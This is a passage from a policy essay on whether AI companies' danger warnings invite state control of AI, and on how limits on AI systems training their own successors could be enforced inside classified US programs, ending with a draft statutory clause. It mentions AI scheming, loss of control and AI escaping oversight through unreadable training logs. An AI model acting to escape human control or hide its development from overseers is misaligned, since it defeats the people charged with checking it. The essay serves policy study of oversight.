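| Gain-of-function pause, 2014–2017 | Federally funded research | No, but private money was free | No clear case | The 2025 order asked for a plan to cover private research |

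## Whether warnings about AI danger invite state control

Warnings about AI danger, as well as laws limiting private developers, might lead governments to take over AI research. In June 2026 the Trump adviser David Sacks argued in a post that AI companies invite nationalization when they compare their product to nuclear weapons. No government lets private companies own nuclear weapons, so a company that claims to be building something comparable gives officials a reason to take it away.

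If Sacks is right, supporters of limits could prompt a state program however carefully they draft the law. To pass it, they have to persuade Congress that automated successor training is dangerous, and the same argument might persuade the Pentagon to do the research itself. The resulting program would not count toward *d*, the displaced share, because the law did not cause it, but it would still be a drawback of campaigning for the law.

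### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures against it, such as secrecy or the seizure of property. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). The speaker has some authority, and the thing said to be in danger is usually the state. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) quotes a description of securitization as "the move that takes politics beyond the established rules of the game".

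The danger from AI may be real, but its size does not determine how people respond to it. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a power plant near a border whose pollution kills ten people a year in the neighboring country. Hardly anyone would expect that country to bomb the plant, but many would expect it to bomb the launch site if a missile from across the border killed five people.

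Buzan and his colleagues thought such a declaration was more likely to succeed if it described a point of no return and a way out, if the speaker had authority, and if the threat resembled things people already feared. Stritzel (2007) finds the theory vague in places and its parts in tension with one another. The theory is also hard to use for prediction, because often the only evidence that an audience was persuaded is what the government did next.

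AI executives only partly meet the condition about authority. They have seen models that nobody outside their companies has used, but they also profit from making those models sound powerful. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) suggests that their audience will be easiest to persuade about abilities it has never encountered, because people have no experience to weigh against the warning. Progress toward a decisive military advantage and rivalry between states would also make the security argument more convincing. On this account, warnings and capabilities both encourage state control, so Sacks's critics cannot dismiss the effect of warnings just by pointing to capabilities.

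### A threat to the nation or to humanity

Macrosecuritization is the same process on a larger scale, with a civilization or all of humanity in danger instead of one state. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied ten attempts to present something as a threat to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, climate change, the ozone hole and AI. According to *Against Aschenbrenner*, he found that the attempts failed when the great powers could not agree that the common danger came first. Governments then returned to protecting their own nations, usually by seeking military superiority.

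Sears did not think failure was inevitable. He counted the responses to the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons as at least partial successes. But his explanation risks being circular. He defines failure as a response by states that is too weak to remove the danger. If the only evidence that national thinking prevailed is that states went on competing, his explanation describes the failure without explaining it. To avoid this, a historian needs records of what leaders believed before they decided.

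*Against Aschenbrenner* applies the theory to *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a government AI project. Aschenbrenner's essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Three of its seven uses of "existential" refer to a race with China, and only one clearly refers to the risk that AI poses to humanity. Aschenbrenner presents himself as describing what governments will do, but *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his description makes a national project more likely.

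By 2026, people who agreed that AI was enormously powerful were drawing very different conclusions from it:

| Who | What is in danger | What threatens it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | The United States and its allies | China building superintelligence first | A government project |
| Ackerman | The public | Private owners of a weapon of mass destruction | Confiscation |
| Sanders | Humanity | Superintelligence itself | A ban and international agreements |
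| Trump | American supremacy | A rival winning the race | Keeping the lead over China |

Two of these people relied directly on warnings from the industry. According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters that it would be irresponsible to let AI leaders continue if they "acknowledge they are losing control". Ackerman drew on an Anthropic researcher's estimate of the risk in calling for confiscation. This is a clear case of what Sacks described, although Ackerman has no power to seize anything.

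The Cairo Review criticizes Anthropic for combining the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety rules with the claim that American companies should keep a decisive lead over China. The company's warnings about AI's dangers strengthen the case for denying the technology to China and give Beijing more reason to regard American developers as part of a military project. Both governments might then bring their developers closer to the state. The article contrasts Anthropic's position with a suggestion by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, that the United States use its lead to build a global safety body that might include China.

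The same warning about AI may also increase state control more in some countries than in others, depending on their institutions. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, and finds that their officials describe the threat in similar terms but respond differently. Chinese officials treat AI threats as challenges to social stability and national development, which leads to broad, state-centered regulation.

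### The nuclear comparison

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, objects to the nuclear comparison because he thinks it is false. Sacks objects to its political effect, which could be the same even if the comparison were true. When asked in March 2026 how Anthropic could have better handled its dispute with the Pentagon, Huang said, "Warning is good, scaring is less good," according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026).

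Huang's detailed argument is mostly about chips. Dario Amodei had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Huang called such comparisons "stupid", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*. He said that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics chips, and that he recommends them to his family but would not recommend an atomic bomb to anyone. In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that computing power resembled enriched uranium. Huang replied that it did the country a disservice to "scare" it into seeing AI as a nuclear bomb, and that China could make its own chips.

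That is a reasonable objection to treating every graphics chip as a weapon, but it is less persuasive about frontier models, since few organizations can train them and a developer had just withheld one from general sale. Patel had conceded that a chip was not a nuclear weapon, but said it could run models capable of attacking American software.

By July, Huang was calling the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense", and he said he feared the administration might overcorrect, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). He also suggested that some companies raised safety concerns to get regulations that favored them. Huang has a commercial interest of his own, since limits on training or exports would reduce demand for Nvidia's products.

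The nuclear comparison could support licensing private AI developers as well as nationalizing them, since after 1954 the United States licensed private reactors while keeping its bombs in state hands. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews other uses of the comparison. Some researchers borrow models of arms races to show that investing in safety can raise the risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. One proposal would keep the peace between rival AI powers by threatening retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure.

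In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) expects nearly the opposite of what Sacks does. He argues that grand, unverifiable claims about AI make regulation look obsolete and private companies look like the rightful guardians of humanity's future. If so, companies that talk about extinction may be protecting themselves from the state. He interprets statements by industry leaders but does not measure how officials reacted to them.

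### Whether silence would be safer

People who defend the warnings reply to Sacks that hiding a danger would be worse, and that governments respond to what models can do, regardless of what companies publish about them.

Whether a company benefits from warning officials about a danger depends partly on how likely they are to discover it anyway. Suppose, using invented figures, that a frank warning leaves the company with a 15 percent chance of a state takeover. If it stays silent, the chance is 5 percent if officials never find out and 50 percent if they do. Silence is then safer for the company only if the chance of discovery is below about 22 percent, so a company with many employees and outside testers might prefer to speak. This calculation leaves out the public, which loses the chance to prepare even if the danger stays hidden from officials.

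The second reply is convincing about hacking, because an agency can test a model's ability to break into computers. It is weaker about AI training its own successors. The National Security Agency's classified tests under the June executive order measure hacking, and the evidence of how much research AI does, and how fast that research is accelerating, is mainly in companies' internal records. Officials who want to know whether AI is close to designing its own successors therefore depend heavily on what companies tell them, and an essay may be the first evidence of this capability that a government sees.

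### The nationalization clause

Two senators put nationalization into a bill before any of the events of 2026. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on September 29, 2025. It would create a Department of Energy testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

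One of the program's eight tasks would be to propose options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The aim of "preventing or managing" its development allows for opposite policies, since a government could take over a company to stop its research or to continue it.

The clause does not authorize a seizure. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) called it ominous and wrote that the program would have to "recommend" such measures, but the clause requires only "proposed options". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* calls it perhaps the bill's most controversial clause, and reports that the sponsors see planning for extreme scenarios as a strength. In MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a reviewer at the institute welcomed the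 clause as a sign that the sponsors took superintelligence seriously.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, used the same phrase in the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft she released in March 2026. Her office's long summary, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the Energy Department program but does not mention nationalization. The following month, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) criticized the draft for directing the department to study nationalization. The foundation also doubted that the department could protect the model weights it collected. Intruders broke into the department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014, and foreign hackers breached one of its nuclear weapons plants in July 2025. A state program might therefore be less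 secure than its supporters assume.

The clause is some of the best evidence for Sacks's argument. When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill, Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos, and no company had said that its models were doubling the pace of research. The bill describes the danger in terms used by AI safety researchers and defines "scheming behavior" and "loss-of-control scenario". It also defines superintelligence partly by a system's ability to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The two senators had evidently heard warnings about future systems, and they wanted officials to consider nationalization among other responses.

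But the sponsors listed it as one option in a bill that is mostly about testing, and Congress has not passed either measure. The Cairo Review describes Blackburn's version as an early sign of contingency planning. The bill also cites concerns about foreign adversaries, jobs and civil liberties, so the warnings about superintelligence were not the sponsors' only motive.

### The order of events in 2026

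If Anthropic's June essay on recursive self-improvement had led the government to intervene, the intervention should have followed the essay. Much of it came earlier:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from general sale because of its hacking ability |
| Mid-May | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, with talks on governing frontier models on the table |
| May 21 | Trump rejects a draft executive order on frontier models |
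| June 2 | Trump signs a revised order |
| Early June | Anthropic publishes its essay; reports appear that the National Security Agency is using Mythos |
| June 5 | Trump signs NSPM-11, on AI for defense and intelligence agencies |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

The essay cannot have prompted a draft order that was ready for signature in May. It is also unlikely to have caused NSPM-11, since a memorandum that replaces an earlier policy takes longer than a few days to write. The essay could still have affected how officials carried out these policies, or how they saw Anthropic when they restricted its models on June 12.

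Mythos is a harder case because Anthropic revealed what the model could do by explaining why it would not sell it, so the dates cannot show whether officials reacted to the model or to the company's warning about it. The announcement helped to bring about both a diplomatic opening and a security program. The Cairo Review attributes the proposed talks with China mainly to Mythos, and reports appeared a few weeks later that the NSA was using the same model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

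According to public reports cited by The Cairo Review, the strongest intervention followed a much narrower warning from Amazon's cloud business about Fable 5's safeguards. The restriction did not depend on anyone comparing AI to a bomb or predicting human extinction. A company that said nothing about extinction would still be exposed to this kind of report from a business partner.

Public warnings became louder in September, when Amodei said the industry should slow down. Trump resisted calls for more oversight, which put him at odds with Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation. Yet the only step Congress seemed likely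 to take before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

The Super Intelligence Force followed in October. That sequence resembles Sears's pattern, because people warned about a danger to everyone and the president responded by talking of a race and setting up a task force under an intelligence official. It gives Sacks less support, since the companies stayed in private hands. The warnings also coincided with better models and a Chinese state visit, and any of these could have led to the task force.

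A survey experiment could separate some of these causes. Researchers would show different messages to randomly assigned groups, such as that AI might kill everyone, that China might build superintelligence first, or that a new model can break into most computers. They would then ask each group whether it supports licensing, a treaty and state ownership. If Sacks is right, the message about extinction should raise support for state ownership, not just for regulation in general. Even a clear result would only describe public opinion, and the people whose views matter most for a classified program may be a few dozen officials.

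### What physicists' warnings led to

The best-known scientific warning that led to a state program is the letter Albert Einstein signed on August 2, 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wrote most of it. They warned President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling the metal from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. They asked only for an official to stay in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore and help speed up the experiments, partly with money from private donors.

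Roosevelt received the letter in October and set up a committee, which provided $6,000 for experiments. Progress was slow for almost two years. Then, in the summer of 1941, a British committee calculated that about 25 pounds of a rare form of uranium would be enough for a bomb. Roosevelt approved a much larger effort that October, and the project eventually cost about $2 billion.

This history supports both sides of the dispute over Sacks's argument. A warning brought the government into the field, and the resulting program was far larger than the one requested in the warning. But the government spent heavily only once it had a credible estimate that a bomb would work. Fear of a rival mattered throughout, although Germany never came close to building a bomb. Aschenbrenner's essay describes the same combination of a powerful new technology and an enemy who might get it first.

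The physicists had much less influence once the program existed. In July 1945, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated surrender terms. It did not reach Truman before the attack on Hiroshima. After the war, scientists campaigned for international control of atomic energy, and the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations in June 1946. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis Jones, 2025) quotes his speech: "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and within weeks of the speech Congress had created the American state monopoly. Scientists helped defeat a bill that would have given the army more control over it.

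Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, offer another explanation for the failure of the atomic talks. They argue that in a world of separate states, policymakers tend to "eternalize" global threats, treating them as permanent. A leader who thinks of a threat that way prepares to live with it and sees little reason to hurry to remove it.

Later warnings about nuclear testing contributed to restraint. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against the tests signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Researchers in St. Louis collected baby teeth and found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The Cuban Missile Crisis had also alarmed their leaders, so the scientists'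 warnings were not the only cause of the treaty. The armed forces also lost little under it, because they could keep testing underground.

The campaign against germ weapons shows that an appeal to national interest can also produce restraint. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, urged the Nixon administration to give up the American program. He argued that developing such weapons would make the United States less safe by showing weaker countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. Nixon could accept this argument out of concern for American security alone.

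A similar case against automated successor training would be that rivals could steal or copy the methods, or that nobody could control the result. Officials might find this more persuasive than a prediction of extinction that leaves them wondering whether China will stop. But Nixon still had nuclear weapons, and a president would want a comparable substitute for self-improving AI.

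## How limits could be enforced inside classified programs

If Congress passed a limit that covered federal agencies, it would still have to check whether they complied. Journalists, competitors and private lawsuits expose many companies that break the law, but they can rarely expose violations in classified programs, whose existence or contents are secret by law. The checking therefore falls to a small number of people with security clearances.

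### Two black boxes

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor who has advised the National Security Council, explains why AI makes it harder to enforce limits inside classified programs. The first black box is the secrecy around national security work, and the second is the AI system itself, whose reasoning even its developers cannot fully trace.

Secrecy and the opacity of AI systems each block the usual way of dealing with the other. In an ordinary secret program, a cleared overseer can ask an official to justify a decision, but an official who relied on an AI system may not know why it gave the answer it did. Outside researchers can test commercial AI systems and publish the problems they find, but they have no access to a system on a classified network. Oversight is also harder if AI agents design the experiments used to train their successors,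 because the only full account of how a model was developed may be logs too long for anyone to read.

Deeks has suggested regulating the riskiest national security uses of AI in the way Congress regulates covert action, with approval by the president and notice to Congress. The United States already has several ways of checking secret work:

| Mechanism | Who gets access | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
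| Reports on special access programs | Armed services and appropriations committees, 30 days before a program starts; for some details, only about eight members | Nothing at once, but they can refuse money in the next budget |
| Covert action findings | Intelligence committees, normally beforehand; sometimes only eight congressional leaders | The same |
| Spending bans | Committees and auditors who can see the accounts | The work becomes unlawful immediately |
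| Inspectors general | An agency's internal watchdog and its cleared staff | Nothing; they recommend changes |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Eleven federal judges and their staff, sometimes with a cleared outside lawyer | They can refuse a request or attach conditions |
| Whistleblower channels | An inspector general, then the intelligence committees | Nothing directly |

### What Congress hears

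A special access program is a classified project with unusually tight limits on who may know about it. The congressional committees that oversee these programs depend on what the Pentagon knows and is willing to tell them. In April 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney assured Congress that one such program, the Navy's A-12 stealth attack plane, was on course. Within weeks the contractors admitted to serious delays and overruns, and Cheney canceled the plane the following January. A Navy inquiry found that the program's managers had played down signs of trouble, so neither Cheney nor Congress had heard about the problems.

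The president must sign a written finding for each covert action. This rule would not cover training a successor model, because covert action means secretly influencing conditions abroad, and training a model in Maryland does not do that. Congress's intelligence committees are entitled to current information about intelligence agencies' other activities, but they have not always received it. In January 1986, President Reagan signed a finding on arms sales to Iran in which he told the CIA not to inform Congress. Congress learned of the sales ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine revealed them.

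Briefing only a few congressional leaders can provide little oversight. In July 2003, after a briefing on the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". He could not evaluate the program without advice, and secrecy rules barred him from consulting his staff. A senator who got a similar briefing on AI systems that train their successors would be worse off, because the person giving it might not understand the system either.

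### Bans on research and spending

Congress has successfully banned a line of secret research before. In 1993, the annual defense act barred the Energy Department from research that could lead to a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons. There is no known violation, and the ban lasted until Congress repealed it in 2003. The Bush administration had complained that weapons scientists were avoiding legitimate work for fear of breaking the ban, which suggests that the scientists took it seriously.

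A funding ban from 2003 worked less well. Congress cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a project at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. But the law made an exception for foreign intelligence tools described in a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that parts of the project had moved to a research office at the National Security Agency under new code names. The ban had thus helped move research into a more secret program. This case shows that a secret exception can let research continue despite a funding ban, but it doesn't show that private research would move the same way, because this work began inside the government.

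From 1984, a ban on aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua applied to the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency involved in intelligence activities. National Security Council staff kept the rebels supplied with $32 million from Saudi Arabia and some of the profits from US arms sales to Iran. A White House lawyer had advised that the ban did not cover the council. To avoid these gaps, a spending ban on AI research would have to cover every agency and money from every source.

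Officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has withheld can go to prison, but no one is known to have been prosecuted for it. Congress more often uses milder pressure. USVI News reported that the 2026 defense act withheld part of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until the armed services committees received unedited video of strikes on boats in the Caribbean. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that the Senate's draft for 2027 also restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Travel restrictions may be enough to get an overdue report, but an official who considered a program vital could travel less rather than comply.

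### Inspectors, judges and whistleblowers

An inspector general can question staff and demand documents inside a secret program. The defense secretary can block an inquiry on national security grounds, but has to explain the decision to Congress. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general found that interrogators had waterboarded prisoners in ways that Justice Department lawyers had not approved, but the interrogation program continued in some form until January 2009.

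Inspectors also depend on the president for their jobs. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews requests for surveillance in secret and can reject them, usually hearing only from the government. A similar court could require an agency to apply for approval before each large training run, and could make approval depend on safety tests.

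The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's experience with telephone records shows how hard it would be to enforce limits inside classified programs. From 2006, the court let the National Security Agency collect records of Americans' calls in bulk, on the condition that analysts search only for numbers they had reason to link to terrorism. In January 2009, the government admitted that an automated system had been checking new records against a list of 17,835 numbers and other identifiers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. The agency explained that no single person there had a complete technical understanding of the system. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that the privacy rules had never worked effectively, and for several months the court required the agency to get approval for each search.

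The court acted firmly once it knew, but it took nearly three years to find out, and it learned from the government it was supervising. The software was also far simpler than a group of AI agents designing a model. Judges who reviewed the training of successor models would need their own technical staff with access to the computers.

An intelligence agency employee who sees a serious problem can report it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies judged a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back for weeks because Justice Department lawyers advised that the reporting law did not cover it. Trump fired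 the inspector general the following year.

The law on these complaints also excludes differences of opinion about public policy. If a researcher feared that a lawful AI project might escape control, her superiors could say she merely disagreed with the policy.

### A rule for secret experiments on people

Rules protecting people in medical experiments have partly reached classified research. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the atomic bomb project injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients, almost none of whom had agreed to it. In 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson ordered researchers on atomic, biological and chemical warfare to get written consent from their subjects. Many of the researchers it was meant for never saw his memorandum because it was top secret.

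By 1991 most federal agencies had adopted the Common Rule, which requires informed consent and review by an ethics board. It applied to secret research too, but boards could waive consent for some low-risk studies, and the rule had no special safeguards for classified projects.

After an Albuquerque newspaper identified some of the patients who had been injected with plutonium, President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in 1994. Its report, published in October 1995, covered about 4,000 government-sponsored experiments. The committee found that officials had kept some of them secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, not to protect national security. It recommended that nobody be allowed to waive the consent requirement in classified research and that independent reviewers examine each project.

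Clinton's memorandum of March 27, 1997, adopted much of this advice. It told agencies to issue a joint rule within a year that would:

- end waivers of consent in classified research;
- tell subjects that the project was classified and, in most cases, who was paying for it;
- put a cleared person from outside the government on each ethics board;
- let any board member who objected to a project appeal to the head of the agency and then to the White House science office.

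The head of the agency would also have to approve each project personally, and the science office would publish the number of projects and subjects every year. An agency that had not issued the rule within a year could not do classified research on people.

The agencies never issued the joint rule, but the Energy Department and the Pentagon put many of the protections, including the ban on waiving consent, into their own internal orders. The Pentagon's version allows classified experiments if the secretary approves, although on a strict reading the memorandum has forbidden them since March 1998. Internal orders are also easier to change than a joint regulation. When the agencies revised the Common Rule in 2017, they left out Clinton's safeguards. They also excluded "authorized operational activities" for defense or intelligence from the definition of research and let each agency decide which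 activities qualified.

Because of the memorandum, two departments with long records of secret experiments now have stricter rules for secret research than for open research. But it relied on agencies to write the rule that would bind them, and nobody outside the executive branch could make them finish it. An AI limit would have the same problem if agencies could decide for themselves which projects counted as successor training.

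### The military AI bills

Congress has written a lot of law on military AI since 2025, but none of the measures below would limit automated successor training. The closest is a provision enacted in December 2025, summarized in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, which required the Pentagon to create a committee on advanced AI by April 1, 2026. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems that approach artificial general intelligence, and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. The committee has to meet only once every three months and has no staff or budget of its own. By June 30, 2026, there was no public sign that it existed, though the Pentagon did not have to announce it.

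The committee could discuss automated research, but it was designed mainly to prepare for advanced AI. An earlier version of the committee, proposed in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), would have had to consider loans and purchase commitments to help the Pentagon adopt such systems.

The same defense act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The requirement excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those used only for research, development or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that these may include the department's most advanced and least visible systems. A project to train a successor system would probably be exempt on both grounds.

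Congress has shown that it is willing to forbid some uses of AI inside the Pentagon. Another section of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act bars the department and its contractors from using DeepSeek and certain other foreign systems, with case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

Only one of the later bills lists automated AI research as something to report. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced it as S. 4656 on June 2, 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would require companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon to report thefts of model weights within 72 hours and "materially concerning model behavior" within seven days. Such behavior includes "automated research and development toward increasingly powerful artificial systems". The defense secretary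 would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees.

This duty would produce no report on a project that the Pentagon itself had ordered, because a behavior counts only if the company had not previously disclosed it to the Pentagon. The bill would also require a senior official to approve risky uses of AI, but only before "operational deployment", which excludes experiments in a controlled environment. An agency could train one successor model after another without reaching that stage.

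Senator Elissa Slotkin's S. 4113, the AI Guardrails Act, restricts uses of AI, not research, but its waiver is a useful model. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, the secretary could waive the ban on autonomous killing for one system for up to a year, and renew the waiver, but would have to certify extraordinary circumstances and notify Congress within five days. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development began. A limit on training successor systems would have to require approval similarly early, because the research itself is the danger.

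Representative Pat Harrigan co-sponsors the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have civilian officials monitor how companies automate AI research, but in June he also offered an amendment to the House's 2027 defense bill that could lead to a Pentagon project. According to the House Rules Committee text, the amendment would have the Pentagon assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop artificial general intelligence, including its size, location and chain of command.

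The 2027 defense act had not passed by mid-October. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version on June 10 by 18 votes to 9 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). Senate Democrats blocked that bill in July because of the war in Iran, and the House passed its own on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the committee's.

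*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate committee's text would forbid AI to decide on a nuclear launch, set detailed rules for autonomous weapons and create a record of system failures and near misses. The House's version would mostly have the Pentagon update its own directive. Liang also notes that the Senate text largely supports wider use of AI agents. Congress would not learn from either version whether those agents were designing their successors.

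### What another country could check

A foreign government cannot rely on American committees or judges, so it would want its own evidence. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, count and weigh material, and take dust samples that can reveal traces of enriched uranium. The inspectors can report a violation to the agency's board, which can refer it to the UN Security Council, but they cannot close a plant.

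The IAEA has failed mainly where governments did not declare their nuclear work. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities at Tuwaitha while scientists worked on a secret weapons program elsewhere on the same site. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared work, but a government still has to let the inspectors in. An AI inspectorate would have less evidence to work with, because a training run leaves no radioactive dust and an operator can delete the files.

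Great powers might accept visits to military sites if they could protect unrelated secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds the United States, China and Russia, any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site on another member's territory. The host may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers. No member has ever demanded such an inspection, so nobody knows how one would work in practice. An inspector checking for AI research would learn very little without access to the computers.

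Satellites are best at detecting the largest projects. A site as large as Amazon's in New Carlisle needs buildings, cooling equipment and power lines that nobody could hide. A program that only had to exceed a legal limit could be much smaller. At the speed assumed earlier for the Lux supercomputer, about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in two weeks. With cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw roughly 1.4 megawatts, which would be hard to notice on a large military base.

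An agency could also train models in a publicly known building. The National Security Agency's data center in Utah was designed to draw 65 megawatts, enough for about 45,000 H100 chips. Satellites and power meters could show that the site was busy, but not whether it was storing intercepted messages or training a model.

Chip records could help because very few companies make advanced AI chips. Chipmakers would report each sale to a register, and inspectors would visit the owners to check a random sample of the registered chips. If 5 percent of the registered chips were doing forbidden work, and an inspector could recognize that work on any chip, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of those chips about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95).

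The sample would not include chips missing from the register. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Even the low figure is ten times what the small cluster above would need. A government with its own chip industry could also divert chips before anyone recorded them. Timed signals sent over the internet could verify the location of some chips, but a classified cluster would not normally be connected to it.

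Recognizing forbidden work is hard even on a registered chip. In a 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors could later have the owner rerun part of the training and check whether the results matched. This could expose a false account of a training run, but it would do less against an agency that used an existing model to look for better methods, because that work may involve only small experiments among many ordinary tasks.

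Outside checks would probably miss a small program, so any assurance about one would have to come from people with access to the work. This gives a rival another reason to care whether American inspectors and whistleblowers have real powers.

### A clause that would bind an agency

A clause on classified programs could close many of the gaps in the earlier laws. It should name the agencies it covers, because courts presume that the word "person" excludes the government. Outsiders with security clearances can inspect secret sites, as the nuclear safety board's staff have done at weapons plants, but AI inspectors would also need the power to stop work. The president should personally sign any waiver, because the Pentagon's leaders have already favored speed. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January memorandum in which Hegseth stated that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks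 of imperfect alignment".

Two weaknesses would remain. A president might claim that the commander in chief's constitutional powers override the clause, or dismiss the inspectors. And people and AI systems share research in so many ways that any definition will leave doubtful cases, so the inspectors, not the agency, should decide those first. In plain words, the clause might read:

1. No one may use AI systems to design, train and test a more capable general-purpose AI model unless people choose the experiments, judge the results and approve each training run. This applies to every federal agency, including the Department of Defense, the armed services, the National Security Agency, the CIA and the Department of Energy with its laboratories. It also applies to their contractors. No agency may pay for, direct or assist such work by anyone else, in the United States or abroad.

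2. An inspection office outside these agencies will employ AI specialists with the necessary clearances. They may enter any government or contractor site with more than 500 advanced AI chips without notice, read the logs and test the models. Agencies must register these sites with the office and keep the logs for ten years. If the inspectors suspect a violation, they may halt the work for 14 days, and a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court may extend the halt.

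3. The president may waive the ban for one named project for up to 180 days by signing a statement of its purpose, its limits and why people cannot do the work themselves. All members of the armed services and intelligence committees, and their cleared staff, must receive the statement before the work begins. The president must also announce publicly that a waiver exists and when it ends. Only a new act of Congress may extend or repeat it.

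4. No agency may spend money from any source on work that this clause forbids, including gifts, foreign funds and money in a classified budget. No classified annex or secret legal opinion may create an exception.

5. Anyone working on a government AI project may report a danger directly to the inspectors or to a member of those committees, even if the project is lawful. No one may punish them for it.
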